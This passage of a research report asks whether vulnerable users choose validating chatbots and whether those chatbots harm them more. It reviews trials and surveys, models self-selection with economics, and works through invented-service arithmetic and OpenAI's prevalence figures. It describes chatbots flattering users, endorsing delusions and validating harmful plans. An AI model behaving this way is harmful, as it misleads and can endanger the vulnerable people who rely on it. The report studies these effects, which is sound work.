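| Stress | Adolescent | 55.8 | 51.6 | 4.2 |

Adolescents who preferred the relational chatbot had worse family relationships and more anxiety and stress than those who preferred the transparent one. Their relationships with other children were also about four points worse than those of adolescents who liked both chatbots equally. They seemed somewhat more isolated, but the differences between individual groups could have been due to chance. Depression didn't differ significantly, but parents answered those questions and may miss a low mood that their children would report.

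With six measures, some differences are likely to look significant by chance. The differences in family relationships and anxiety remain significant after a strict correction for this. The result for relationships with other children narrowly misses the corrected threshold, and the one for stress is considerably weaker. When Kim and colleagues adjusted for diagnoses and earlier chatbot use, one factor at a time, the differences in anxiety and relationships remained, but the difference in stress mostly disappeared.

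The adolescents who preferred the relational chatbot had an average anxiety score of 51.3, which is close to normal. They made up two thirds of those who expressed a preference, so their average can't differ much from that of the whole group. The smaller group that chose the transparent chatbot was more unusual, with an average of 44.9, half a standard deviation below the reference population's average.

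A rough calculation shows how much sorting this would produce. If anxiety scores follow a bell curve in each group, with the full sample's standard deviation of 10.8, about 21% of those who preferred the relational chatbot would score above 60, compared with 8% of those who preferred the transparent one. Among adolescents who chose one chatbot over the other, about 93% of these very anxious ones would have chosen the relational chatbot, as would about 81% of the rest.

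If a company offered these two chatbots and everyone chose the one they said they preferred, the relational chatbot would have more than twice the other's rate of very anxious users through selection alone. Its users would still be only slightly more anxious than adolescents in general.

These preferences might not carry over to a real service. The adolescents read about 350 words of someone else's conversations and never talked to either chatbot. A chatbot's promise always to be there might appeal at first but become tiresome with repeated use. Also, only about 35 adolescents chose the transparent chatbot, so replacing a few of them with other children could noticeably change that group's averages.

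We also can't tell whether anxious children are drawn to chatbots that seem to care, or whether children became more anxious after spending their evenings with such chatbots. More than half of the sample had used a companion app. The adolescents filled in the mood questionnaires after reading the conversations, so a story about being ignored by classmates might have reminded some of them of their own troubles.

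The last difficulty is that the adolescents' choice wasn't a test of sycophancy, because neither chatbot endorsed a false belief or a bad plan. The relational chatbot validated more. When the student felt that nobody cared, it said that it cared, whereas the transparent one suggested that groups sometimes overlook good ideas without meaning to. But the two also differed in tone, in their claims to have feelings and in their promises of company, so an anxious adolescent who preferred the relational chatbot may have wanted comfort rather than agreement.

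### Loneliness and other risks

The evidence on loneliness among adults points the same way but is weaker. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, an app for talking to chatbots that play characters. If lonely people turn to chatbots to make up for a lack of company, users with fewer close friends and relatives should be more interested in companionship.

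Zhang and colleagues measured that interest in three ways. They recorded whether people named companionship as their main reason for using the app (11.8% did) and whether they described their favourite chatbot in words such as "friend" or "partner" (51% did). They also estimated how much of the conversation was companionable in chat histories donated by 237 people.

People with smaller social networks were more likely to name companionship as their main reason for using a chatbot. The link was about as strong in people's own descriptions but fell just short of statistical significance, and there was no link in the chat histories. Network size, age, gender, relationship status and time on the app together accounted for only about 3% of the variation between users in whether they named companionship as their main reason. Single people were slightly less likely to name it, which fits poorly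 with the idea that people use chatbots to make up for missing relationships.

People with small social networks reported telling the chatbots more about themselves. They may therefore be more exposed to a chatbot's effects, good or bad, even if they are only slightly more likely to seek one out as a friend.

People who used Character.AI mainly for companionship also reported lower well-being. Zhang and colleagues point out that relying on chatbots could reduce well-being, or that people who already felt low could be more likely to seek company there. Because the survey covered only Character.AI users, it shows what different users wanted from that app, but not who would choose a validating model over a restrained one.

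People who explain their own choices give reasons both for and against a validating model. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from r/ChatGPT, all from the second half of 2025, for *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026). Users who valued ChatGPT's validation often described trauma, low self-esteem or a lack of supportive people in their lives. Some said it had helped them recognise abuse or get through a crisis, and a few said it had saved their lives.

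Other vulnerable users wanted less validation. One person with health anxiety complained that ChatGPT agreed with everything. When they asked for figures about illnesses, it supplied them without question, which left them stuck in a cycle of worry. Many users wrote instructions telling ChatGPT to challenge them, and some moved to competitors they found blunter. People who know that reassurance worsens their anxiety have a good reason to choose a less validating model.

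Noshin and colleagues estimated from word lists that about 10% of the forum discussion expressed positive feelings about sycophancy or related behaviour and about 9.5% expressed serious concerns. These rough counts don't show how often vulnerable users welcome such behaviour or worry about it.

For psychosis, the closest evidence concerns people who keep talking to a chatbot rather than people who choose one. *Characterizing the spiral*, a review of delusions associated with AI, cites Moore and colleagues' finding that users tended to continue a conversation when the chatbot endorsed their delusions. The endorsement may have kept them talking. But people with the strongest delusions may write the most and draw more agreement from the chatbot, which would produce the same pattern.

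### The study that is missing

No published study appears to have measured people's vulnerability first and then observed which model they used. Ibrahim and colleagues let people talk to the chatbots and choose, but reported no measure of the choosers' vulnerability. Kim and colleagues measured vulnerability, but asked people which of two transcripts they preferred. The campaign survey of GPT-4o users included questions about health, but its respondents had already chosen the model and wanted to save it.

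The missing study would start with questionnaires on matters such as loneliness, depression and delusional beliefs, before participants had used either model. Participants would then spend several weeks on a service that offered both a validating model and a less validating one, and could switch at any time. The models would need to be equally capable and equally warm, so that a preference for one could be attributed to how much it agreed with users. Repeating the questionnaires each week would show whether participants' choices followed lasting traits or passing states.

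A study of whether vulnerable people prefer a validating model would have to recruit them deliberately. An experiment with 500 participants, one in ten of them vulnerable, would include only 50 vulnerable people. It would reliably detect a difference only if they chose the validating model about 20 percentage points more often than the other participants. It would usually miss a 10-point difference, which could affect millions of people on a service with a billion users. Detecting that difference reliably would take roughly 370 people in each group.

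Companies could do this more easily than universities, because their systems already record which model each subscriber selects. They would need volunteers to fill in the questionnaires and agree to have their answers linked to their model choices.

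## Are the people who choose a validating model harmed more by it?

Even if vulnerable people prefer a validating model, it could harm them, help them or have no effect. No published experiment appears to have let people choose such a model for everyday use and then measured its effects on those who chose it. But economists have worked out how people sort themselves among jobs and insurance plans, and several teams have run trials in which researchers chose which chatbot participants used.

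### Risk and effect

Imagine a service with a million users, 100,000 of whom choose its validating model. If everyone used the restrained model, 5 in 1,000 of those 100,000 would have a mental health crisis this year, compared with 1 in 1,000 of the other users. Because people at higher risk are more likely to choose the validating model, its users will have five times the crisis rate of other users even if the model has no effect on anyone.

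Suppose researchers assign models at random across the whole service and find that the validating one adds 1 crisis per 1,000 people. For 100,000 choosers, that would mean 100 extra crises, but only if they respond to the model as everyone else does. If it adds 4 per 1,000 among choosers, it causes 400 crises. If it steadies most choosers, it may even prevent some. A forecast of harm therefore depends on how differently the model affects the people who choose it (selection on effect), and researchers can't learn that by comparing the two models' users.

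To see why, let $V_c$ be the choosers' crisis rate on the validating model, $R_c$ the rate they would have had on the restrained one, and $R_o$ the other users' rate on the restrained model. Then

$V_c - R_o = (V_c - R_c) + (R_c - R_o)$

The first bracket is the effect on choosers and the second is selection on risk. If the model adds 4 crises per 1,000 choosers, the company sees a gap of 9 − 1 = 8 per 1,000, with 4 from each bracket. The company never observes $R_c$, so it can't tell how much of the gap comes from each.

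People who choose a validating model may also be harmed more by it because they were already at higher risk. Suppose the model raises everyone's risk of a crisis by a fifth, and the rate without it is 5 per 1,000 among people who choose it and 1 per 1,000 among everyone else. Using the model would add 1 crisis per 1,000 in the first group but only 0.2 in the second. The choosers would suffer five times as much extra harm even if they weren't unusually sensitive to flattery. Nobody yet knows whether validating chatbots multiply risk in this way.

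### Sorting by expected gain

The economic theory of such choices goes back to Roy's "Thoughts on the Distribution of Earnings" (1951), in which people choose between hunting and fishing. Each person takes up whichever trade pays them more, as Autor explains in the MIT lecture slides *Comparative Advantage, Self-Selection, and the Roy Model* (2026). Someone who could earn 100 a week by hunting and 120 by fishing will fish, even if she is the best hunter in the village, because her choice depends only on the difference between what she could earn in each trade.

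Workers in Roy's model do well by choosing their own trades. *The Empirical Content of the Roy Model* (Honore and Heckman, 1990) shows that, under Roy's original assumption about how skills are distributed, free choice also leaves earnings less unequal than random assignment to trades would. If people chose chatbots the way Roy's workers choose trades, the validating model would attract the people it suits. A man who needs encouragement to apply for jobs would pick it, and a man prone to grandiose schemes would avoid it. A trial that assigned people to models at random would then overstate the harm the validating model does when people can choose.

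People who choose the validating model also differ from one another. Autor applies Roy's idea to heart attacks, where surgery can greatly benefit the patients it suits best and harm those it suits least. Similarly, people who only slightly prefer the validating model may respond to it differently from those who strongly prefer it.

Health insurance provides evidence that people's choices depend on how strongly an option will affect them. *Selection on Moral Hazard in Health Insurance* (Einav, Finkelstein and colleagues, 2013) studied workers at a single firm who could choose among health plans. People tend to use more medical care when insurance pays for it, which economists call moral hazard. The workers who chose more coverage also appeared to increase their spending more in response to it.

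When an employer introduces a health plan with a high deductible (the amount patients must pay before the insurance contributes), the workers who would cut back most on care tend to avoid it. Einav and colleagues conclude that the employer could therefore overestimate the savings if it bases its estimate on how much an average worker would cut back. A company that predicts the effects of an optional chatbot from its average user could similarly estimate too high or too low.

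A strong response can be beneficial. As *Moral hazard and selection for voluntary deductibles* points out, insurance gives people access to expensive care they couldn't otherwise afford. Some of the workers who spent much more on care under a generous plan may have been those who needed that care most. Likewise, a user who responds strongly to validation could be someone who finally feels able to leave an abusive partner.

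### Comfort now, harm later

In Roy's model, workers choose by pay, which is also the outcome they receive. Chatbot users may instead choose by how a conversation feels, while any harm, such as a damaged friendship or lost money, appears weeks later. In the choice experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, for example, people preferred the sycophantic chatbot because it made them feel understood, not because it gave better advice. Choosing for comfort will protect people only if those who get the most comfort also tend to suffer the least harm.

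The formula for self-selection in Autor's slides shows how much this matters. Let $h$ be the extra harm that the validating model does to a person, with average $\mu_h$ and standard deviation $\sigma_h$ across all users. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between that harm and the model's extra appeal to the person. If both follow bell curves and everyone above a certain level of appeal chooses the model, the average harm among choosers is

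$\mu_h + \rho\,\sigma_h\,\lambda$

where $\lambda$ is how far the choosers' average appeal lies above everyone's average, in standard deviations. It is about 0.7 if 54.6% of people choose the model, as in the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, and about 3.4 if only 0.1% do. With a correlation of 0.3, the choosers' average harm would be 0.2 standard deviations above the general average for the popular model and a full standard deviation above it for the rare one. With a correlation of −0.3, it would be below the average by the same amounts. The figure for the rare model is rough, because it depends on the far tail of the bell curve.

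The answer depends on the sign of $\rho$, the correlation between how much validation attracts people and how much it harms them. Roy's reasoning suggests that $\rho$ is negative, since people avoid what is bad for them. It would be positive if the same circumstances made validation both attractive and dangerous. For example, a man with nobody to talk to may badly want agreement and also have nobody to question his plans. No study has measured $\rho$.

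There is, however, good evidence that a more appealing model isn't always more beneficial. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) made the language model Llama-3.1-70B more or less "relationship-seeking" by adding a fixed pattern to its internal calculations and varying the pattern's strength. At one extreme the model joked, professed feelings and showed personal interest in the user, and at the other it was cold and formal. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five strengths. Participants talked to their chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

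In the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, partly because people had come to find the cold versions more engaging. But sadness at the end of conversations grew over the month, and it grew faster with the relationship-seeking versions. By the end of the month, people who had used those versions were also about 6 points more interested in seeking AI companionship.

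None of this measurably helped or harmed people's emotional health, a combined measure of depression, anxiety and well-being. The confidence interval excludes a difference between the two kinds of chatbot of more than about 0.05 standard deviations in either direction. Loneliness and social connection did not clearly differ either.

The topic mattered slightly more. People assigned to emotional topics ended the month with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations worse than those assigned to politics. Compared with a separate group who had only one conversation with the chatbot, the politics group improved but the emotional-topics group did not. Kirk and colleagues therefore suspect that people assigned to emotional topics missed a benefit rather than being directly harmed, though they didn't randomise people between the one-conversation group and the others.

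Over time, 23% of participants liked the chatbot less but became sadder to leave it, a pattern that Kirk and colleagues describe as a sign of dependency. For every 23 people assigned to a relationship-seeking version rather than a cold one, about one more showed this pattern. When the conversations were also about emotional topics, it was about one more for every 11. The classification is based on these two trends over four weeks and is not a diagnosis.

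Appeal and attachment both peaked at half the maximum friendliness and were lower at the maximum. The typical model released in 2025 was already at about 0.3 on this scale. A moderately friendly model could therefore attract more people, and make them more attached, than an extremely friendly one.

These findings complicate any study of what people choose. If using a chatbot makes people want it more, a preference recorded after months of use is partly a result of that use. Most of the people who campaigned for GPT-4o could have used it for more than a year, so their wish to keep it doesn't show whether it was good or bad for them. Kirk and colleagues varied friendliness and simulated emotion, which is different from varying how readily a chatbot endorses a bad plan.

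### Do the effects concentrate in vulnerable people?

Ibrahim and colleagues tested agreement more directly. In the three-week trial mentioned earlier, 1,364 Americans used a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, a challenging one or none. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal problems. The researchers chose situations in which uncritical support could do damage, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

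By the end, people who had used the sycophantic chatbot were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than those who had used the neutral one, averaging 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale. The difference is about a fifth of a standard deviation, on a measure that the researchers had listed in advance as exploratory. Those who had used the sycophantic chatbot spent no less time with other people, and their emotional well-being was no worse.

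The explanation may lie in what people come to expect from others. In another experiment, 592 people discussed a problem with either the sycophantic or the neutral chatbot, then imagined raising it with someone close to them. Those who had used the sycophantic one expected to need slightly more effort to be understood, and felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough. But in a further experiment with 1,099 people, one sycophantic conversation didn't make participants blame the other person in a conflict more than a neutral conversation did.

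If harm concentrates in isolated people, these effects should be stronger in those with weaker social ties. Ibrahim and colleagues found no sign of that. In the three-week trial, people's earlier trust in AI advice made no detectable difference to the main outcomes either. In the experiment with 592 people, how close they were to the person they had in mind didn't matter. These results are some of the best evidence against selection on effect, since the researchers planned the tests in advance and assigned the chatbots at random.

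This finding is limited because satisfaction with social contact was not one of the trial's four main outcomes, and the sycophantic chatbot had no clear average effect on three of those four: feeling understood by other people, intellectual humility and an inflated view of oneself. It did have a clear average effect on the fourth, which was how inclined people were to take personal problems to the chatbot rather than to friends and family.

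Differences between subgroups are also hard to detect. Suppose a sycophantic chatbot has an average effect of 0.2 standard deviations, all of it in the half of people with weaker social ties. By a rough calculation, a trial with about 340 people in each group would detect the difference between the halves about three-quarters of the time. If only one person in ten were especially susceptible, the effect on them would have to be about 0.7 standard deviations larger than on everyone else for the trial to detect the difference reliably. Ibrahim and colleagues can therefore rule out a strong dependence on ordinary differences in social ties, but not a moderate extra effect in a small group.

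Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, measured vulnerability more broadly. They assigned 183 people to chat with the companion app Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day over three weeks, and 155 finished. Replika had no significant effect on loneliness, social health or relationships compared with the games.

Guingrich and Graziano then divided the 78 Replika users into a more vulnerable group of 31 and a less vulnerable group of 47, based on mental health conditions, loneliness, social health, self-esteem and neuroticism. The vulnerable group didn't report a larger impact on their social lives, but this is weak evidence about harm. With so few people, the comparison could reliably detect only differences of about 0.65 standard deviations or more. They also measured the size of the impact regardless of its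 direction, so a person whose friendships had suffered could get the same score as one whose friendships had improved.

In the same study, participants who said on the first day that they wanted someone to talk to "right now" tended to see the chatbot as more human, and those who saw it as more human reported larger effects on their relationships, mostly good ones. General loneliness didn't predict how human the chatbot seemed. A passing need for company may therefore matter more than general loneliness, and a questionnaire about lasting traits could miss the people a chatbot affects most.

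Most participants didn't become attached to Replika. Four weeks after the trial, 14 of the 65 Replika users who answered a follow-up survey had kept using it at all, while 40 of 65 word-game players had kept playing. Guingrich and Graziano did not report whether those 14 were among the more vulnerable participants.

### Heavy use and attachment

The main evidence that some people fare worse comes from a study by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. They recruited 2,539 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and 981 finished. The researchers assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally engaging voice. Participants chose how long to talk beyond the minimum.

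Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* that people who talked to a chatbot longer ended the month lonelier, less sociable and more dependent on it. This held even after they adjusted for earlier scores on the same measures. People who tended to become more attached to others also ended up lonelier, and people who had used companion chatbots before became more dependent.

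We would expect this pattern if chatbots harmed susceptible people more. But the trial had no group without a chatbot, so people who attach strongly might have become lonelier that month anyway. A failing relationship may also lead someone to talk to ChatGPT more. Fang and colleagues describe the results on personal traits as exploratory and say that controlled experiments would be needed to establish the cause.

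Among people who were already highly dependent, those randomly assigned to the engaging voice ended the month less dependent than those assigned to text. The text version validated users' feelings more often, in about 15% of its messages compared with 11% for the engaging voice. The result could mean that the emotionally expressive voice was better for dependent people, or equally that the more validating version was worse for them. Text and voice also differ in many other ways, and the researchers first measured dependence after a week of use, when the chatbot could already have affected it.

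Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, also followed about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode on the real service. Most of them rarely showed signs of emotional involvement, but about a tenth did so regularly. For most users, these signs stayed level or declined over time, but they increased in a small group. The researchers couldn't tell whether ChatGPT or events in people's lives had caused the increase. It is also still unknown which users would have been better off with a different model.

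### Thirty decisions

The strongest evidence against the worry comes from an experiment by Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. About 1,500 American adults each made ten decisions from a pool of 30, such as how much money to share with a stranger, how much to invest in the stock market or how large they thought a tax bill would be. Before getting any advice, they said which way they were leaning.

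For each decision, the researchers then randomly gave participants an ordinary chatbot, a more sycophantic one or no chatbot. The sycophantic version had instructions to help people feel confident in their leaning and their reasons for it. Conversations lasted about three minutes. If chatbots push people further in the direction they already favour, the gap between people with opposite leanings should widen.

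| Chatbot | Shift among people leaning towards a higher answer | Shift among people leaning towards a lower answer | Change in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −0.113 | +0.103 | −0.216 |
| More sycophantic | −0.012 | +0.021 | −0.033 |

The figures are in standard deviations of the choices people made without a chatbot. The ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap by about a fifth, even though 62% of the considerations it raised favoured the user's leaning. It moved people away from their leaning because the other 38% included facts and objections they could use. It also made people more accurate in tasks with a correct answer. Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82% expected the gap to widen.

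Extra sycophancy raised the share of supportive considerations to 77% and removed almost all of the narrowing of the gap between people's views. Even so, their views ended up no further apart than those of people who had no chatbot.

Conlon and Schwardmann also looked for selection in three ways. One was to ask participants after each conversation whether they wanted the same chatbot for a later decision, and to honour the answer for a small random share of them. About 65% said yes, but the figure was 1.5 percentage points lower for the more sycophantic version. That difference is small and only weakly significant, so it is better evidence that people don't strongly want extra sycophancy than that they dislike it.

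Before receiving any advice, participants also said whether they would rather discuss the current decision with a chatbot or save the conversation for a later one. The narrowing was, if anything, stronger in the tasks they wanted to discuss, whereas it should have been weaker if people sought advice where it distorted their judgment most. People mostly wanted help with complex questions and those with a correct answer, as Roy's theory would predict.

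People who used AI at least weekly were not more susceptible to sycophancy, and their choices converged more than those of less frequent users. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that experienced users have learned to discount a chatbot's flattery. Alternatively, people who get good information from chatbots may use them more often, which would also be sorting by benefit.

This is the only one of these experiments to measure both what people wanted and how it affected them. But the choice it covers is when to ask for advice, not a lasting choice between models. The main article doesn't report whether the people who asked for the sycophantic chatbot again were those whose decisions it had affected most. That comparison would come closest to measuring selection on effect, and the experiment recorded the data for it.

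### People in crisis

Unlike delusions and suicidal thoughts, most of the economic decisions involved questions on which a chatbot could offer useful facts. Someone estimating a tax bill, for example, can discount the chatbot's praise and keep the facts. If a man wrongly believes that his neighbours are spying on him, the chatbot can't check, and its agreement gives him no information that could correct the mistake. He may also be less able than other people to recognise the agreement as flattery. Conlon and Schwardmann warn that sycophancy could have stronger effects on decisions closely tied to a person's identity.

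The trials were also too small to provide much evidence about rare crises. If a condition affects one person in 1,000, a sample the size of Kirk and colleagues' would include about two people who have it, and the other trials' samples would include one or two at most. About 800 of Kirk and colleagues' participants used a relationship-seeking chatbot, if the five groups were equal. Even if none of them had been seriously harmed, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 270, or about 370 of every 100,000 people who choose such a chatbot.

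Participants also used the chatbots lightly. In the OpenAI and MIT trial, people averaged about five minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged less than half an hour. Ibrahim and colleagues erased the chatbot's memory after every conversation, so it couldn't build on a belief it had endorsed the day before.

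## What does choice do to safety figures averaged over all users?

Trials with one or two thousand participants are too small to show much about rare crises. A company with a billion users has enough cases to study, because a condition that affects one person in 1,000 affects a million of its users. But companies mostly publish averages over all users, which a small group barely changes. In October 2026, OpenAI said that teenagers spend less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and that fewer than 2% of them use it for more than three hours at a stretch (Geo News, *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day*, 2026). The average alone wouldn't show that some teenagers use it for that long.

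The same thing can happen when users choose between models. How far the overall figure moves depends on the numbers, so an example helps.

### An invented service

Suppose a company has so far offered only a restrained model and now adds a validating one. Let $N$ be the number of users, $s_g$ the share of them who belong to group $g$, $u_g$ the uptake (the share of that group who choose the validating model) and $a_g$ the risk that the model adds for those who choose it. By offering the model, the company adds this many harms:

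$H = N \sum_g s_g\,u_g\,a_g$

We multiply each group's share by its uptake and its added risk, add up the results for all groups, and multiply by the number of users. If the model protects a group, the added risk $a_g$ is negative and the company prevents harm in that group.

The invented service has 1,000,000 users, and 2% of them are vulnerable. A "harm" is a serious event such as a psychiatric emergency.

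| Group | People | Uptake of the validating model | Weekly risk, restrained model | Weekly risk, validating model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable | 20,000 | 20% | 1% | 4% |
| Others | 980,000 | 1% | 0.02% | 0.03% |

For vulnerable people, the added risk is 3 percentage points, so the formula gives 1,000,000 × 0.02 × 0.20 × 0.03 = 120 extra harms a week. For everyone else, it gives 1,000,000 × 0.98 × 0.01 × 0.0001, or about 1 extra harm a week. Offering the validating model therefore raises the total from 396 harms a week to 517.

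| Who | People | Harms with the restrained model only | Harms with both models on offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable people who switch | 4,000 | 40 | 160 |
| Vulnerable people who stay | 16,000 | 160 | 160 |
| Others who switch | 9,800 | 2 | 3 |
| Others who stay | 970,200 | 194 | 194 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 396 | 517 |

The validating model has 1.4% of the users but 32% of the harms. Most of its users are not vulnerable, and only about three of those 9,800 come to harm in an average week, one more than without the model. Someone who interviewed a random handful of its users could easily conclude that it was harmless.

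Most of the added harm comes from sorting. If the same 13,800 people had been a random sample of all users, only 276 of them would have been vulnerable, and the model would have added about 10 harms. An A/B test would lead the company to expect the same number.

### What the company would see

The company's overall rate of harm rises from 0.040% to 0.052% of users a week, an increase of 12 people in every 100,000. Among the vulnerable people who switched, the rate rises from 1% to 4%.

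The overall change is small in absolute terms but detectable. Harms have risen by 31%, and a weekly count of about 400 rare, unrelated events normally varies by only about 20 in either direction. A company that counted harms accurately and changed nothing else that month would notice 121 more. Averaging makes the harm look smaller, but hiding it would also require another factor, such as a less popular model, poor measurement or another change at the same time.

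The effect depends heavily on how popular the model is. If uptake in both groups were a fourteenth as high, the model would have about 0.1% of users and add about 9 harms a week, raising the total by only 2%. On a service with a billion users, that would still mean almost 9,000 more people harmed each week.

The restrained model's weekly rate of harm falls 9%, from 0.0396% to 0.0359%, although the company hasn't changed the model. The rate falls because a fifth of the vulnerable users have left, so the remaining users are a safer group. If the company had also released a minor update that month, its engineers might well credit the update. The drop isn't evidence about the validating model either, because it would be just as large if the people who left were thriving.

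Comparing the two models' users misleads in the opposite direction, by overstating the validating model's effect. The validating model's users come to harm at a rate of 1.18% a week, 33 times the rate among the restrained model's users. But the same people would have suffered 42 harms on the restrained model instead of 163, so the validating model has multiplied their risk by 3.9.

With the same $V_c$, $R_c$ and $R_o$ as before (the choosers' rates on the validating and restrained models, and the other users' rate), the ratio splits into two factors:

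$\frac{V_c}{R_o} = \frac{V_c}{R_c} \times \frac{R_c}{R_o}$

Here, 33 = 3.9 × 8.5. The 3.9 is the effect on choosers, and the 8.5 is selection on risk, because choosers were already 8.5 times as likely to come to harm as those who stayed.

Subtracting the rates instead of dividing them gives a gap of 114.5 per 10,000 users a week, of which 87.7 is the effect on choosers and 26.8 is selection on risk. The effect on choosers makes up about three quarters of this gap, whereas selection was the larger of the two factors in the ratio. Both calculations are correct. A company that wants to know how many people it is hurting needs the difference, since 87.7 per 10,000 choosers gives the 121 extra harms. A critic who quotes the factor of 33 as the model's effect overstates that effect more than eightfold.

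A model that helps people could look dangerous if its users were already at high risk, just as a good hospital can have a high death rate because its patients are sick. Suppose the validating model halved the risk of the vulnerable people who chose it, from 1% to 0.5%, and made no difference to anyone else. It would prevent 20 harms a week, but its users would still come to harm at more than four times the rate of the restrained model's users. A journalist who saw both rates could easily take them as evidence that the validating model was harmful.

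Finally, suppose the company makes the restrained model 35% safer in the same month as it introduces the validating one. The total is then 393 harms a week, slightly fewer than the original 396. The company could truthfully announce that its service had become safer, even though harms among the vulnerable people who switched have risen from 40 to 160. Harms among all vulnerable users have risen from 200 to 264, while harms among everyone else have fallen from 196 to 129.

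The right comparison is with the 257 harms a week that would have occurred if the company had offered only the safer, restrained model, not with the original 396. By that comparison, offering the validating model as well adds 136 harms a week. But the company can only estimate the 257, because the service with only the restrained model doesn't exist.

Improvements this large can happen while an older model is still available. In October 2025, when paying users could still select GPT-4o, OpenAI estimated that an update to GPT-5 had reduced replies that fell short of its standards by 65% in difficult mental health conversations and by about 80% in conversations about emotional reliance. Fewer poor replies don't necessarily mean a proportional drop in harm, and OpenAI was already sending some of GPT-4o's sensitive conversations to the newer model, which would have reduced the added risk. Still,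 a falling total across all users during those months would have been weak evidence that people who chose GPT-4o were doing well.

### OpenAI's prevalence figures

OpenAI published its estimates of how many ChatGPT users show signs of serious distress along with that update.

| Sign | Share of users active in a week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
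| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Possibly heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The suicide figures don't measure exactly the same thing, because the share of users includes only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. Some people appear in more than one row, so adding the rows would overstate the number of users in distress.

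Platformer calculated that 0.07% of more than 800 million weekly users was 560,000 people. By the same calculation, each of the other two groups had about 1.2 million. A year later, OpenAI's *Helping teens learn, plan, and shape the future of AI* put the number of ChatGPT users at 1.2 billion. If that is a weekly number and the shares haven't changed, 840,000 people a week now show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 1.8 million show signs of suicidal planning.

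These are counts of people who show signs of distress, whatever the cause. OpenAI points out that such symptoms exist in every society, so a service this large would have many users with psychosis even if its chatbot never made anyone worse. In the terms of the invented service, the figures combine the risk users already had with the risk the models added, pooled across all models.

A weekly figure also doesn't show whether the same people have signs of psychosis or mania every week. If they do, the yearly share of users is also 0.07%, but if they are different people each week, it could be as high as 3.6%. In the first case, a person could stay on an unsuitable model for months while the weekly figure remained at 0.07%.

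False alarms can also make a rise in the average look smaller than it is. OpenAI compares its task to testing for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Suppose the true share is 0.07%, and the software flags nine in ten of these users but also wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others. The company would report 0.16%. If true cases rose by 31%, as in the invented service, the reported figure would rise by only 12%, because the number of false alarms would stay the same.

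OpenAI warned that its estimates could change substantially as it refined its definitions and methods, and that later figures might not be comparable with earlier ones. A change of 10 or 20% from one year to the next could therefore come from changes in how OpenAI measures.

These limits matter when we compare OpenAI's figures with the 0.1% of users who still chose GPT-4o each day when OpenAI announced its retirement. That share is larger than the share who show signs of psychosis or mania, so in principle everyone with those signs could have been using GPT-4o. However, the GPT-4o figure is for a day in early 2026, while the psychosis and mania figure is for a week in late 2025. If the 0.1% is a share of weekly users, and each person chose GPT-4o on three days a week, then about 0.23% of users chose it at least once that week. With 800 million weekly users, that is 1.9 million people.

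If these people showed signs of psychosis or mania at ten times the usual rate, or 0.7%, that would be about 13,000 people a week. Even if GPT-4o had caused all of these cases and retiring it had ended them, the share for the whole service would have fallen only from 0.07% to 0.068%. OpenAI reports two decimal places, so the published figure would still have been 0.07%.

The same arithmetic also limits how much harm GPT-4o could have caused by then. Its users could have made up half of everyone with signs of psychosis or mania only if 15% of GPT-4o users showed such signs in any given week, and nothing published suggests a rate that high. Most people in distress on ChatGPT in January 2026 were almost certainly using other models. OpenAI could have done far more for them by improving the default model than by withdrawing GPT-4o, though improving the default would have done little for anyone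 GPT-4o was harming.

### What OpenAI has published since

OpenAI doesn't appear to have published newer estimates of how many users show these signs. Its later safety documents are mostly about how each model replies.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), published two weeks after the prevalence figures, includes early results on how often the new models gave undesired replies in sensitive conversations with real users. OpenAI collected these results during A/B tests and warned of wide error bars, because such replies are very rare and the tests were fairly small. It gave the direction of each change but no rates. GPT-5.1 Instant may have been slightly worse than its predecessor on emotional reliance, with low statistical confidence. OpenAI continues these measurements after launch, and they become more precise as more people use the model. But by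 then those people may have chosen the model, so a change in the rate could come from the users as well as from the model.

Before launching GPT-5.5, OpenAI tested it with a method that avoids this problem. It took anonymised conversations between people and the previous model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, and had GPT-5.5 write a new final reply to each. Software then checked the new replies for violations of OpenAI's policies. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) estimates, for instance, that about 0.056% of replies might violate the harassment policy before any other safeguards act.

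Because both models answer the same conversations, a difference between them can't come from a difference in who the users are. The method works well for testing a model that will replace the old default, since most of the same people will go on to use it. It is less suitable for an optional model, whose users may bring very different conversations. The method also replaces only the last reply. If a man has spent an hour describing a conspiracy to a model that kept questioning it, a validating model has one chance to agree with him. In real use it could have agreed from the first message, and the conversation might have gone very differently. OpenAI calls the method experimental and reports that its estimates are sometimes significantly biased.

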